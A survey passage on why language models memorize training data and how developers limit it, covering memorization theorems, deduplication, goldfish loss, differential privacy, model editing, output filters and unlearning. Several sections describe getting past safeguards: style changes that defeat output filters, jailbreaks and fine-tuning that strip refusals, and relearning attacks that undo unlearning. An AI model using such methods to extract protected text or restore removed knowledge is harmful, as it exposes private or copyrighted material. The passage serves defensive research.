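Collecting five times as much data reduces the added error by more than half. The table also implies that a uniform limit affects groups unequally. If a dataset combines a group with 50,000 examples and one with 10,000, each with 5,000 separate subpopulations, the smaller group's error rises by more than twice as much. When two groups are the same size, the added error is also about twice as high for the one whose members are more varied.

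### Why a learner may have to store irrelevant detail

Memorizing a label takes only one bit if there are two classes. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that some tasks require far more. For these tasks, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the optimum must store on the order of nd bits about its training set, where n is the number of examples and d is the length of each in bits. The whole dataset contains only about nd bits, so the learner must store a constant fraction of the information in it.

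They measure storage as I(X; M | P), the information that the model M provides about the dataset X to someone who already knows the source P perfectly. This is a form of unintended memorization. All of these bits are irrelevant to the task in the sense that they would not help a learner that knew the source.

In one of the tasks, examples are strings of d bits, and the learner has to assign a new string to its cluster. Each cluster has a small set of fixed positions, where all its members have the same values. The bits at all other positions are uniformly random. The learner isn't given the fixed positions.

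Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits and a cluster has 300 fixed positions. Two members of the cluster agree at those 300 and, by chance, at about half of the other 9,700, or about 5,150 in total. Unrelated strings agree at about 5,000 positions, give or take 50. A learner that has kept its one example in full can set a cutoff halfway between the two numbers and be wrong about 7 percent of the time. If it keeps only 1,000 positions chosen at random, the expected agreement is 515 for members and 500 for unrelated strings, give or take 16, and the error rises to about 32 percent. The same method works for choosing among many clusters, but each cluster needs somewhat more fixed positions.

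The 9,700 coin flips don't help a learner recognize the cluster, but a single example doesn't show which bits they are, so a learner that drops bits loses useful ones at the same rate as useless ones. Brown and colleagues proved that no cleverer summary of the examples avoids this problem. A learner that already knew the fixed positions could recognize the cluster from just 20 of them, because only about one in a million unrelated strings would match all 20. Storing those 20 positions and their values takes under 300 bits.

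Another of their tasks is a simplified version of language modeling. Each subpopulation has a reference string of random bits. A training example is an opening stretch of that string, of random length and with some bits flipped by mistake, and the model has to predict the next bit. New cases can stop at any position, so every bit in the example may be needed. With only one copy, the learner doesn't know which bits are mistakes and has to store those too. For the version without mistakes, Brown and colleagues give an explicit bound. A learner within ε of the lowest possible error stores at least

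(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

about its one example, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The average length of an example is (d + 1)/2. With ε at 1 percent, the learner therefore has to store about 86 percent of an average example.

A near-optimal model for such tasks also has to be large. A million singletons of 1,000 bits each contain a billion bits, and storing them at 3.6 bits per parameter would take about 280 million parameters. With enough data, a far smaller model might suffice for the same task, because the learner could identify which details matter.

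### How more examples reduce the requirement

The bound proved by Brown and colleagues relies on singletons, so it no longer applies once the learner has seen several examples of every subpopulation. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out what happens between one example and many. They consider a single cluster and a learner that must decide whether a new point belongs to it or to the background. From here on, n is the number of examples from that cluster.

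In their Gaussian task, an example is a list of d numbers, each combining a weak signal from the cluster's center with a lot of random noise. The signal is just strong enough for one example to be enough. Averaging n examples keeps the signal and divides the variance of the noise by n, so the learner can use only about d/n of the coordinates. Feldman and colleagues proved that any learner that does clearly better than guessing must store on the order of d/n bits about its examples, beyond what it has learned about the center.

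For the task with fixed positions and coin flips, which they call the sparse Boolean case, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2^(2n). With two examples, the learner can discard every position where the two differ. In the cluster with 300 fixed positions out of 10,000, that leaves about 5,150 candidates, and a third example reduces them to about 2,725. The share of fixed positions among the candidates roughly doubles with each example. The number of positions the learner has to keep is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so each new example cuts it to about a quarter.

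| Examples of the cluster | Gaussian case, d/n | Sparse Boolean case, d/2^(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 2 | 5,000 bits | 625 bits |
| 3 | 3,333 bits | 156 bits |
| 10 | 1,000 bits | Outside the proven range |
| 100 | 100 bits | Outside the proven range |

These figures, for d = 10,000, leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the requirement scales. The Gaussian lower bound holds for any number of examples, but Feldman and colleagues know of a learner that nearly matches it only when there are at most on the order of √d examples, about 100 here. Their sparse Boolean bound holds only up to a small multiple of log d examples. It also subtracts a term of order √d × log d, which is about 900 here and exceeds the 625 bits in the second row. For strings this short, the bound may therefore guarantee nothing once there are two examples.

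In a version of the Gaussian task that uses bits instead of real numbers, the required memorization falls as d/n until n, the number of examples, reaches about √d. With more than about √d × log d examples, the learner can reconstruct the cluster's center and needs to store almost nothing about individual examples.

When data has many clusters, the memorization each one requires adds up. Suppose there are a million equally common clusters. With a million examples, many clusters have only one example. With 14 million, almost none do, but in the Gaussian case a typical cluster still requires about a fourteenth as much memorization as a cluster with one example. More data therefore reduces memorization gradually.

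This works only if the examples differ from one another, because the differences show which details are accidental. A thousand copies of a software license all have the same wording, so averaging them removes nothing, and each copy trains the model further on the same accidental details. These theorems are therefore consistent with the finding that models reproduce repeated passages more readily.

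### Tests on images and text

The theorems show that memorization is valuable if the data has a long tail, which they assume. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested whether memorized examples help real image classifiers. To measure label memorization, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets that each contained 70 percent of the data, a method that Zhang and colleagues later applied to text. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

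About 32 percent of the ImageNet training images had a label memorization of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorized images helped accuracy more than average ones, but the difference was modest, and losing a third of the training set did little harm in either case.

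The theory also predicts that memorizing an example should help a model with new examples of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang tested this by searching for memorized training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
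| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as expected if that image was the only example of its kind. MNIST had very few such pairs, which is also expected because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

For CIFAR-100, the researchers then removed the training images in these pairs and trained new networks. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. On the 888 closely related test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

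When the influence exceeded 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series. Such pairs reflect how people collected the datasets more than the way rare things occur in the world. But more than 80 percent of the influences were weaker than that, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

Memorization also happened mostly in the layers before the last one. When Feldman and Zhang trained only a new last layer on top of a finished network's internal signals, 38 CIFAR-100 images had a label memorization above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the full network.

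Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran a similar test on text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to sort questions by topic. To avoid training thousands of models, they estimated how a model's prediction on an example would change if that example counted slightly less in training. The most memorized reviews were unusual. Among negative reviews, 36 percent of the phrases in the most memorized tenth were positive, compared with 23 percent in all negative reviews and 15 percent in the least memorized tenth. One of the most memorized negative reviews opens by praising the film's promise and premise.

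On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy on new text markedly more than removing random ones. The theory predicts this result, but these are classification tasks with at most 10,000 training examples, and the researchers updated only the model's last layers.

Both Zhang and colleagues and Morris and colleagues found that models that generate text also memorize unusual examples most. These results match the theory's account of which examples a model memorizes, but they do not measure whether memorizing unusual examples made the models better at predicting other text.

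### Applying the theorems to language models

Feldman and colleagues argue that the theorems are relevant to language models because these models are also classifiers. A language model predicts a token for each context, so each token in the vocabulary is a class. Its internal representations place contexts with similar meanings close together, forming clusters, many of which have only a few examples in the training data. Deciding whether a new context belongs to a rare cluster is much like the tasks in the proofs.

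One weakness of this argument is that it assumes rare kinds of text are independent of one another. Brown and colleagues make this assumption in their proofs and call it a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. Feldman's inequality does not require independence, but it leads to memorization only where other data leave the label uncertain. How well the independence assumption fits depends on the text. Other training text does not help a model predict a stranger's phone number, but a rarely cited statute shares its grammar, structure and much of its vocabulary with thousands of others, so a model needs to memorize only what sets it apart.

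The theorems also concern classification, where error is the number of wrong labels. A language model can reduce its loss on a rare passage by making the right token somewhat more likely, without ranking it first. And it can get one token right in a rare context without being able to recite 50 in a row. So Feldman's theorem could at most require a model to store many isolated facts about which token comes next.

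The assumption of near-optimal accuracy fits language models least. If a sixth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model belonged to singletons, and each token took 3 bits to store, the singletons would contain about 7.5 trillion bits, roughly 260 times the model's estimated capacity. The model cannot memorize them all, so its accuracy must fall short of the optimum.

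Feldman also showed that label memorization, averaged over a training set, equals the gap between a learner's accuracy on its training examples and on new ones. Classifiers that go through their data many times can have a gap of 20 percentage points or more. Banaei and colleagues found that seeing a document once barely improves a language model's predictions of it, so a model that sees most documents once probably has a very small gap. It therefore memorizes little of each document on average, and makes more errors on rare material as a result.

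For language models, the theorems are best read as showing that not memorizing worsens performance, which a developer can choose to accept. A larger model can store more singletons and so come closer to the optimum, so training favors using extra capacity for rare text even when the developer would prefer that it did not. This part of the argument does not depend on meta-memorization or interference, and would still hold if researchers found a training method that avoided both.

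### Stored information and extractable text

As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, a theorem showing that a model stores information does not imply that anyone can extract it. Suppose a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to recite and the model has stored 100 of them. It will then produce the passage with a probability of 2^(−50), or about once in a million billion tries. With 140 bits stored, it would do so about once in 1,000 tries. A model can therefore hold most of the information in a passage that is still practically impossible to extract, and a little more training can then make the passage extractable. Cooper and colleagues' results for *The Da Vinci Code* show the same gap between storage and extraction in a real model.

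Recognizing something doesn't always require being able to reproduce it. A website can check a password using a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Models usually offer less protection because they respond to near matches as well as exact ones. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with simple classifiers trained on artificial data from their cluster task. An attacker who could only submit inputs and see the outputs searched for inputs that the model rated most likely to belong to a chosen cluster. On average this recovered more than 97 percent of the bits in the singletons, because the strings closest to the stored example scored highest. They did not test language models, and they leave open how far such recovery works in general.

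The theorems are therefore consistent with an accurate model that stores rare text without reciting it. They also suggest that a developer who blocks recitation should not assume the information is gone.

These results also do not show that a model has to keep exact wording. In the cluster task, the learner stores coin flips because it cannot tell which details matter. A language model has learned much of this from other text. For example, it has learned that the same fact can be phrased in different ways, so given one sentence about a village's population, it could in principle keep the number and discard the phrasing. Ordinary pretraining does little to encourage this, since the loss depends on predicting the exact next token. Some verbatim recall may therefore come from what developers train models to do, and not from what answering questions well requires. Merullo and colleagues' experiment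 supports this for reasoning, which survived almost intact when they removed most verbatim recall, but recall of facts suffered more.

The theorems also don't show that a model needs one field of knowledge to be good at another. In Feldman's inequality, the extra error from not fitting a singleton falls entirely on new cases from the same subpopulation. A model that never trained on virology would do worse on virology, but nothing in the theorem implies that it would do worse on contract law. Similarly, in the CIFAR-100 experiment, almost all the lost accuracy was on test images that had depended on the removed training images. But the theorem doesn't prove that the damage stays local, because its simple model gives an example from one subpopulation no way to help with another, apart from what the labels reveal about each other.

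Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a case where the benefits of memorization do extend to new examples. In their mathematical model, each example combines a few features, some common and some rare, and the right answer is the sum of their effects. A learner that fits its training data can recover the effects of many features it has seen only once, and then handle combinations that never occurred in training. For a combination of t such features, the expected squared error is at most about t × σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training answers.

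Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in small networks that add the values of three handwritten characters. They inserted characters that each appeared once in the training data. Networks that had memorized these could handle new sums containing two of them. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay had kept them from memorizing, or if they processed all three images together instead of one at a time.

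These tasks are very simple, but they show a kind of failure that Feldman's inequality leaves out. A model without knowledge of virology could also fail at questions that combine virology with statistics, even if it were excellent at statistics. It would not have to get worse at statistics, unless the virology texts had also been teaching it some.

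## Reducing recall of particular texts

The theorems show that limiting memorization hurts performance, but not by how much for an ordinary language model. Researchers have measured this loss for several methods. Some change the training data or procedure, and others change the trained model's weights or only its output. Most are much better at preventing a model from repeating a text's exact wording than at preventing it from revealing the information in the text.

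### Removing duplicates

Developers usually start by deleting repeated text from the training data, because repetition accounts for so much of what models recite. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found many repeats even in datasets that had already been deduplicated. One 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web text.

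"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" describes two programs for removing repeated text. One deletes extra copies of any string of at least 50 tokens, which removed 7.2 percent of the tokens in C4. The other deletes documents that nearly match another document, such as a news story published on several sites. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each reduced version, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9 percent of the tokens in these texts belonged to strings of 50 tokens or more copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents cut the share to 0.19 percent, and removing repeated strings cut it to 0.14 percent.

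Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text. Their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose only on text that had near-copies in the original training set. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was almost 3 points lower for the model trained without repeated strings. Deduplication therefore seems to do little harm, but Lee and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on memory, such as answering factual questions without a source. They also warn that repeated strings often credit someone, so a model trained without them could learn the content but not the attribution.

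Deduplication also leaves some recall in place. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models and confirmed the reduction, but concluded that no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of data catches every duplicate, partly because "duplicate" can reasonably be defined in several ways. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence from Shilov and colleagues that models can piece a passage together from texts that only partly overlap. Singh and colleagues found that large models can memorize some documents after a single pass, so even perfect deduplication would not prevent all recall.

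### Diluting a text and placing it early

A developer can also make a model less likely to memorize a text by adding more text of other kinds to the training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. The training data included inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, with up to 256 copies of each. These insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller dataset and 0.016 percent of the larger one. Matching models trained without the insertions served as controls, and the insertions did not harm general performance.

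With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every test when it trained on 500 billion tokens. Forgetting between repetitions could explain this. In the earlier formula, where each repetition adds 10 bits and 95 percent survives until the next one, a model can store at most 200 bits about a passage. If the gaps are five times as long, only about 77 percent survives each gap and the limit falls to 44 bits, far below the 150 needed to recite 50 tokens. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how dilution could prevent a model from reciting a passage.

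Dilution does little to protect texts with many copies in the training data. Wei and colleagues ran membership inference on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using passages from little-read books. They used the model's loss to tell a passage in the training data from one outside it, and were right 54 percent of the time when the training passage had one copy, 73 percent with 16 copies and 99.6 percent with 64. The larger model also memorized more than the smaller one at every number of copies, so a developer who increases model size along with the data loses some of the benefit of dilution.

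The order of training data also affects memorization. When Wei and colleagues put all the insertions in the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, the final model had not memorized them, but putting them in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. A developer could therefore put sensitive documents first. However, the insertions included biographies and test questions, so early placement seems to make the model lose the facts along with the wording.

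### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the training objective instead of the data. Their goldfish loss skips about one token in every k:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but it never learns to predict them in that passage. When it later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at each one, and a wrong guess usually takes it off course.

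Skipping tokens at random would fail for repeated text, because the model would learn each token from some of the copies. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to skip a token based on the 13 tokens before it, so every exact copy has the same gaps. The number 13 is a compromise. With only 7 preceding tokens, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" correctly. With many more, small differences between copies would change the gaps, and the model would gradually learn the whole passage.

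"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" describes a deliberately extreme test in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles under the ordinary loss and none under the goldfish loss, which left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss calculation. The paper also reports pretraining 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, including 50 copies each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages. The models trained with the goldfish loss reproduced these passages about as poorly as a model that had never trained on them. In 81 percent of cases, their first error came at a token the loss had skipped.

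Later tests used larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* compared the two losses at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using book excerpts.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that after 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, on a scale where 1 means that the output contains the whole original in order. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4 at every model size, although the loss skipped only 2 percent of tokens. Performance on standard benchmarks was about the same or better. Each 500-token continuation in the test would contain about ten skipped tokens, but about 36 percent of 50-token passages would contain none, so skipping so few tokens may not protect short passages.

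Singh and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with the goldfish loss, skipping half the tokens. Exact recall fell to about the level of the control articles in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. It rose slightly in the larger model as training went on, probably because that model had memorized some of the skipped tokens in its original pretraining. This is good evidence that the method works at large scale, at least when a developer uses it from the first time the model trains on a text.

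The main drawback is slower learning. A model that skips a quarter of its tokens has to read 26.7 billion to match ordinary training on 20 billion. Hans and colleagues otherwise found no systematic loss of ability. Adding Wikipedia to the training data improved the goldfish models' answers to yes-or-no questions as much as the ordinary model's, which suggests they learned the content without the exact wording.

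The method is not guaranteed to work, and determined attackers can partly get around it. When the loss had skipped few tokens, Hans and colleagues recovered more text with a search that followed 30 possible continuations at once than with greedy decoding. Skipping a third of the tokens remained effective against this search. Membership inference also still worked, and one version identified well over 60 percent of the repeated passages with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

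### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. A training algorithm A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Adding one example can therefore make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

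To achieve this, a developer computes the gradient g of each example separately and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit C, a step called clipping:

g → g × min(1, C / ‖g‖).

The developer then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to update the weights. Clipping limits how far any one example can move the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. A pattern shared by thousands of examples still stands out from the noise.

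Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this procedure at Google to pretrain VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. They set ε to 2 and δ to about 1 in 9 billion, and treated each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one example. Suppose a sequence contains a random seven-digit phone number. A model trained without that sequence would produce the number once in 10 million tries. Training on the sequence can raise that chance by a factor of about e², or 7.4, to at most about 1 in 1.4 million.

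The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition, because each additional copy in a separate sequence multiplies the limit by 7.4. The limit is about 1 in 3,400 with four copies and 89 percent with eight. This matters for VaultGemma because its training mixture included some documents up to seven times. These limits describe the worst case, though, and actual recall was far lower. Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no recall, even when they allowed 10 percent of those tokens to differ, while every earlier Gemma model they compared showed some.

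Differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's ability. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 (2019). The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average share of a model's factual statements that were correct.

| Test (score in percent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
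|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The gap was largest on trivia, which fits the theory that limiting memorization hurts performance most on rare material. But differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. Training also required very large batches, about 518,000 sequences each, to keep the noise from drowning out the signal. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through its dataset.

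### Steering repeated text into separate neurons

Ideally, a model would store memorized passages in a part that a developer could later remove. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found that ordinary training does not produce such a part. They trained small models on children's stories, some of which appeared 128 times, and then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for reciting them. This worked fairly well for strings of random tokens, but removing natural stories did more damage to the model's other predictions. They also proved, for a simplified network, that training tends to store natural text in the features it uses for general language.

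The first remedy tried was to let repeated text change only one group of neurons and all other text change only the rest. Models trained this way learned more slowly, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated text still hurt performance because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the main small-scale test, 70 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were active for every text. The rest formed a pool, and each text's identifying number determined which 30 percent of the pool was active whenever that text appeared. The shared neurons could learn from repeated text, but training on other texts kept overwriting what those neurons stored about a particular passage. The pool neurons were active less often, so this gradient interference affected them less and they accumulated the passage-specific details. After training, the researchers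 switched off the whole pool. The loss on repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on mostly ordinary web text. Switching off the pool closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models predicted new stories at least as well as a model trained on deduplicated data, so they kept the benefit of repetition while losing much of the memorization.

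These results are promising but still some way from practical use. The larger model was trained on only 2 billion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it had about 3 bits of capacity per token, compared with 0.002 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It is unclear whether the separation would survive with so little capacity. The method also needs consistent labels for copies of the same text. It still worked when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but much less well at 50 percent. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss but did not test whether anyone could still extract the stories.

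### Editing a finished model

The curvature-based edit by Merullo and colleagues does not require changes to training. The model's loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to weight changes in certain directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage. The loss averaged over a large amount of text therefore looks flat in these directions, but stays curved in directions that many texts use.

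To find the flat directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the signals entering each weight matrix and the gradients coming back. From these they derived input directions with strengths μⱼ and output directions with strengths λᵢ. Each pair of one input and one output direction corresponds to one component of the matrix, with a curvature of about λᵢ × μⱼ. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. They did this in only three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B.

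The edit cut exact recall of memorized training passages from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. It also cut exact recall of famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune it, to 16.1 percent. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that needs a list of passages to remove, did nearly as well on passages from the same source as its list, but the model still recalled 60 percent of the quotations.

The edit spared logical reasoning but weakened arithmetic and recall of facts. The model could still answer questions almost as well as before when the source was in the prompt. When it had to rely on memory, it lost much more accuracy on less common facts. Accuracy barely changed on the best-known relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on who runs which company.

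The damage to arithmetic could be very narrow. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out every step as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, but its score on computer science questions from the same test did not.

Recitation therefore seems to share weights with arithmetic and rare facts far more than with reasoning. The model may have memorized its sums, but Merullo and colleagues point out that exact calculation may instead need precise, specialized directions, which look flat on average because few texts use them. In either case, a developer who removes these directions to reduce recitation also loses some of the model's arithmetic and its recall of rare facts.

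The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. The unedited 1-billion-parameter model scored 23.19, so the edit erased about nine-tenths of the larger model's advantage. Some memorized text could also still be recovered. When the researchers shifted where the prompt started, the average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

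Unlearning methods that target particular texts are imprecise. Wei and colleagues tried three of them on their 8-billion-parameter model, aiming to remove half of the texts with 256 copies and keep the other half. All three weakened recall of the targeted texts, but they also weakened recall of similar texts that the model was supposed to keep.

### Filtering the output

A developer can also check the model's output against an index of the training data, without changing the model itself. If the next token would complete a forbidden string, the system chooses a different one. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presents an efficient filter that blocks every exact match, and shows that memorized text still gets through.

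The filter leaves the passage in the model's weights, so when it forces a change, the model can make a trivial substitution and carry on with the original. A user can also ask for a slightly different style, such as all capital letters, and a simple filter will find no match even though any reader would recognize the text. Ippolito and colleagues found that small changes of style in the prompt easily defeated their filter, and that sometimes even the original prompt was enough. A filter that also catches close paraphrases would block more of these outputs, but it would need a similarity threshold and would sometimes block legitimate summaries.

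Filters still help prevent accidental copying without reducing the model's abilities. But they work only when the developer controls the output, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a filter. Safeguards on commercial systems can also fail, as Ahmed and colleagues showed by extracting novels.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Largest model tested |
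|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | None | Possible loss of useful repetition and attributions | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Dilution | None | Training on several times as much text | 8 billion |
| Early placement | None | Facts fade along with the wording | 1 billion |
| Goldfish loss | None | A third more text if it skips a quarter of tokens | 405 billion, in further training only |
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each sequence | Large losses, especially in factual knowledge | 1 billion |
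| Memorization sinks | None | Labels for repeated texts | 1.7 billion |
| Curvature-based editing | None | Worse arithmetic and recall of facts | 7 billion |
| Exact-match filter | No exact matches in the output | Blocks wanted quotations too | Does not depend on size |

The goldfish loss has the best evidence at large scale, and deduplication has the smallest drawbacks. Developers can combine the two. Hans and colleagues suggest using the goldfish loss only on documents from high-risk sources, which would reduce the extra training it requires. Differential privacy protects text that occurs once much more strongly, but its measured drawbacks would be hard to accept in a general-purpose model. Most other tests used small models, so their results may not hold for larger ones, which need fewer repetitions to memorize a passage. Size may help in some cases, though, since larger models lost less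 ability when Ghosal and colleagues switched off the sinks.

### Why exact wording is the easiest target

To recite a long passage, a model has to get every token right, so a small loss of accuracy makes recitation much less likely. Methods that cause a few errors can therefore nearly eliminate recitation while leaving most of the stored information in place.

Facts are harder to remove because a model can learn them from many different sentences. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and could still recover personal details with high accuracy. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases revealed more than the one trained on as many exact copies. Varied wording apparently made the facts easier to retrieve in new contexts. However, models trained on paraphrased test questions failed to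 answer the originals, so a model can keep the content of a text without being able to use it for every purpose.

This difference helps more with copyright than with privacy. Copyright generally protects how a work expresses facts, not the facts themselves, so a developer may be able to solve much of the problem by breaking up the wording. But copyright can also cover expressive elements beyond the literal text, which a paraphrase may preserve. In a privacy case, the fact itself usually has to stay secret.

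Short secrets are also hard to protect because the goldfish loss skips few of their tokens. If it skips a quarter of all tokens, then in a seven-digit phone number with one token per digit, it skips fewer than two digits on average and has a 13 percent chance of skipping none. An attacker who recovers the other digits would often need to try only 10 or 100 numbers. If the phone number also appears after different sentences, the loss skips different digits each time, and the model can eventually learn them all.

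## Withholding or removing a field of knowledge

A field of knowledge is much harder to keep out of a model than a single phone number. Its facts are scattered over many documents, often inside text about something else, so a developer can't list the passages that teach it. Much of the same text teaches things the model should know. Researchers use "forget domain" for the knowledge a developer wants a model to lack and "retain domain" for the knowledge it should keep.

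In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how much medical text is mixed with other text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because small models can learn enough of it to test. In their collection of educational web pages, about 23 percent of documents had no medical tokens, while in 37 percent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A classifier that judged whole documents labeled 18 percent of them medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting them would remove as much ordinary text as medical text, and most of the remaining documents would still contain some medicine. Small amounts can matter. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations scattered through English pages.

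Developers also have to decide where the field ends. Rathi and Radford counted virology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics. Other choices would be just as defensible, and each would remove a different amount of biology from the model.

### Refusing and not knowing

Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights. A user may still get an answer with a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Neither method can recover knowledge the model never had, although someone could still teach it to the model.

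A test score can't show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it, because the model gives no correct answers in either case. The researchers Deeb and Roger designed a test that can. They split the facts to be unlearned into two sets that reveal as little as possible about each other, and apply unlearning to both. They then fine-tune the model on the first set and ask about the second. The fine-tuning text doesn't contain the answers to the second set, so if the model now gets them right, the unlearning had only hidden them.

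### What unlearning changes

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training: it changes the weights to raise the loss on forget-domain text. On its own this soon damages the whole model, so developers usually add a second term that preserves performance on the retain domain:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain,

where λ sets the balance between the two. A widely used method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal signals instead. If h(t) is the signal for a token t in forget-domain text, the first term becomes

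L_forget = Σ ‖h(t) − c × u‖²,

where u is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. Training pushes the signals for the forget domain toward u, so the later layers receive almost no usable information about the subject. The second term keeps the signals for other text close to what they were.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied why such changes are easy to reverse. They recorded the internal signals of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-domain text and ranked the directions in which the signals varied. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly moved the signals along these directions, and later fine-tuning often undid more than 90 percent of that movement. In a simplified mathematical model, the share that fine-tuning reverses along direction k is

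1 − e^(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is now a constant that depends on the training setup. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 95 percent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Dominant directions carry patterns that many texts share, so almost any related text helps to restore them.

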